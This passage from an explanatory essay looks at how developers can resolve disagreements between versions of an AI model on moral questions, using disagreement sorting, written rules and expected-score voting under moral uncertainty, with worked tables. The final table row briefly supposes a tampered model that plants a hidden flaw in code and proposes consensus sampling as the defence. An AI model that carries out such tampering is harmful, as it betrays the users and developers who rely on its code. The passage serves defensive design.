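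The developer would run the versions on many requests, set aside requests where a single version changes its answer when the wording changes, and sort the remaining disagreements by the conflict behind them. People would then write a rule for each common conflict and give the reasons for the rule. After retraining with the new rules, the developer could check whether the new versions still disagree.

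Sorting disagreements matters because many have little to do with values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why human annotators disagreed about replies and found that the request was unclear in about a fifth of cases. Length was a factor in 38 percent of cases in one dataset and 44 percent in the other. Only 4 to 5 percent involved a choice between complying and refusing. If model versions disagree for similar reasons, asking the user to clarify would settle many disagreements without any new rule. Developers who score their models with other language models should be careful, because these judges tend to give a model a lower score for asking.

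A written rule has an advantage over a consensus target because users can read it, object to its reasons and ask for a change. But people need time to agree on a rule, and models can still interpret it differently. Disagreement between versions also reveals only the gaps in the rules that versions fill in different ways. If all ten versions permit a lie that nearly half of the raters would forbid, comparing the versions won't reveal the problem.

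Whoever writes the rule may be unsure which view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how someone who finds several moral theories plausible should act. If a developer treats each version's view as a theory, and the share of versions holding that view as the probability that it is right, majority voting means choosing the option most likely to be best. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject that approach because it ignores how much is at stake. Where different theories' scores are comparable, they favour multiplying each theory's score for an option by the theory's probability, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

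Suppose the versions score three replies to the daughter. Seven give 10 to writing the lie, 8 to drafting an honest letter and 0 to a bare refusal. Three give −20, 10 and 8. (The scores are invented.)

| Rule | Write the lie | Honest letter | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best option | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Points for each option beaten in each ranking | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Expected score | 1.0 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
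| Expected score after rescaling | 0.22 | 0.56 | −0.78 |

The lie wins the vote, but the honest letter has by far the highest expected score, because the seven like it almost as much as the lie and the three strongly oppose the lie. The second row shows the Borda count, a points system the paper suggests for theories that only rank options. The lie wins that count by one point, but the letter would win if the split were six to four.

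With expected scores, a version that gives very large numbers can outweigh all the others. The last row deals with this by rescaling each version's scores to the same spread, which the book recommends when theories have no common scale. Agreement among seven versions out of ten still does not amount to a 70 percent probability when the versions share most of their training and many of their errors, and no rule fixes that. Asking for scores at all may be the most useful part of the exercise, since the letter would never have come up in a vote between writing the lie and refusing.

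### Which response suits which request

The right response depends on why the versions split, and their written reasons are usually the best clue.

| Why the versions split | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | "Help me talk to Dad about the car" | Ask what the user wants |
| They disagree about a fact | Whether the father's eyesight meets the legal standard | Look it up, or refer the user to someone who can test it |
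| A few raise a serious danger | The flatmate who has stopped eating | Weigh the stakes and pass on the warning, even from one version |
| A few cite something the rest overlook | A doctor can arrange a driving assessment | Show the argument to the other versions and ask again |
| Tastes differ and either answer is harmless | How solemn a eulogy should be | Offer several versions' replies and let the user choose |
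| Two written principles conflict, and often | Well-meant lies to relatives | Decide in the specification and give the reasons |
| The values conflict in an unusual case | Whether to break a promise to someone who has died | Give the considerations on each side and say that it is a close call |
| Someone may have tampered with a model | A hidden flaw in a piece of code | Use consensus sampling, and abstain if the models don't overlap |
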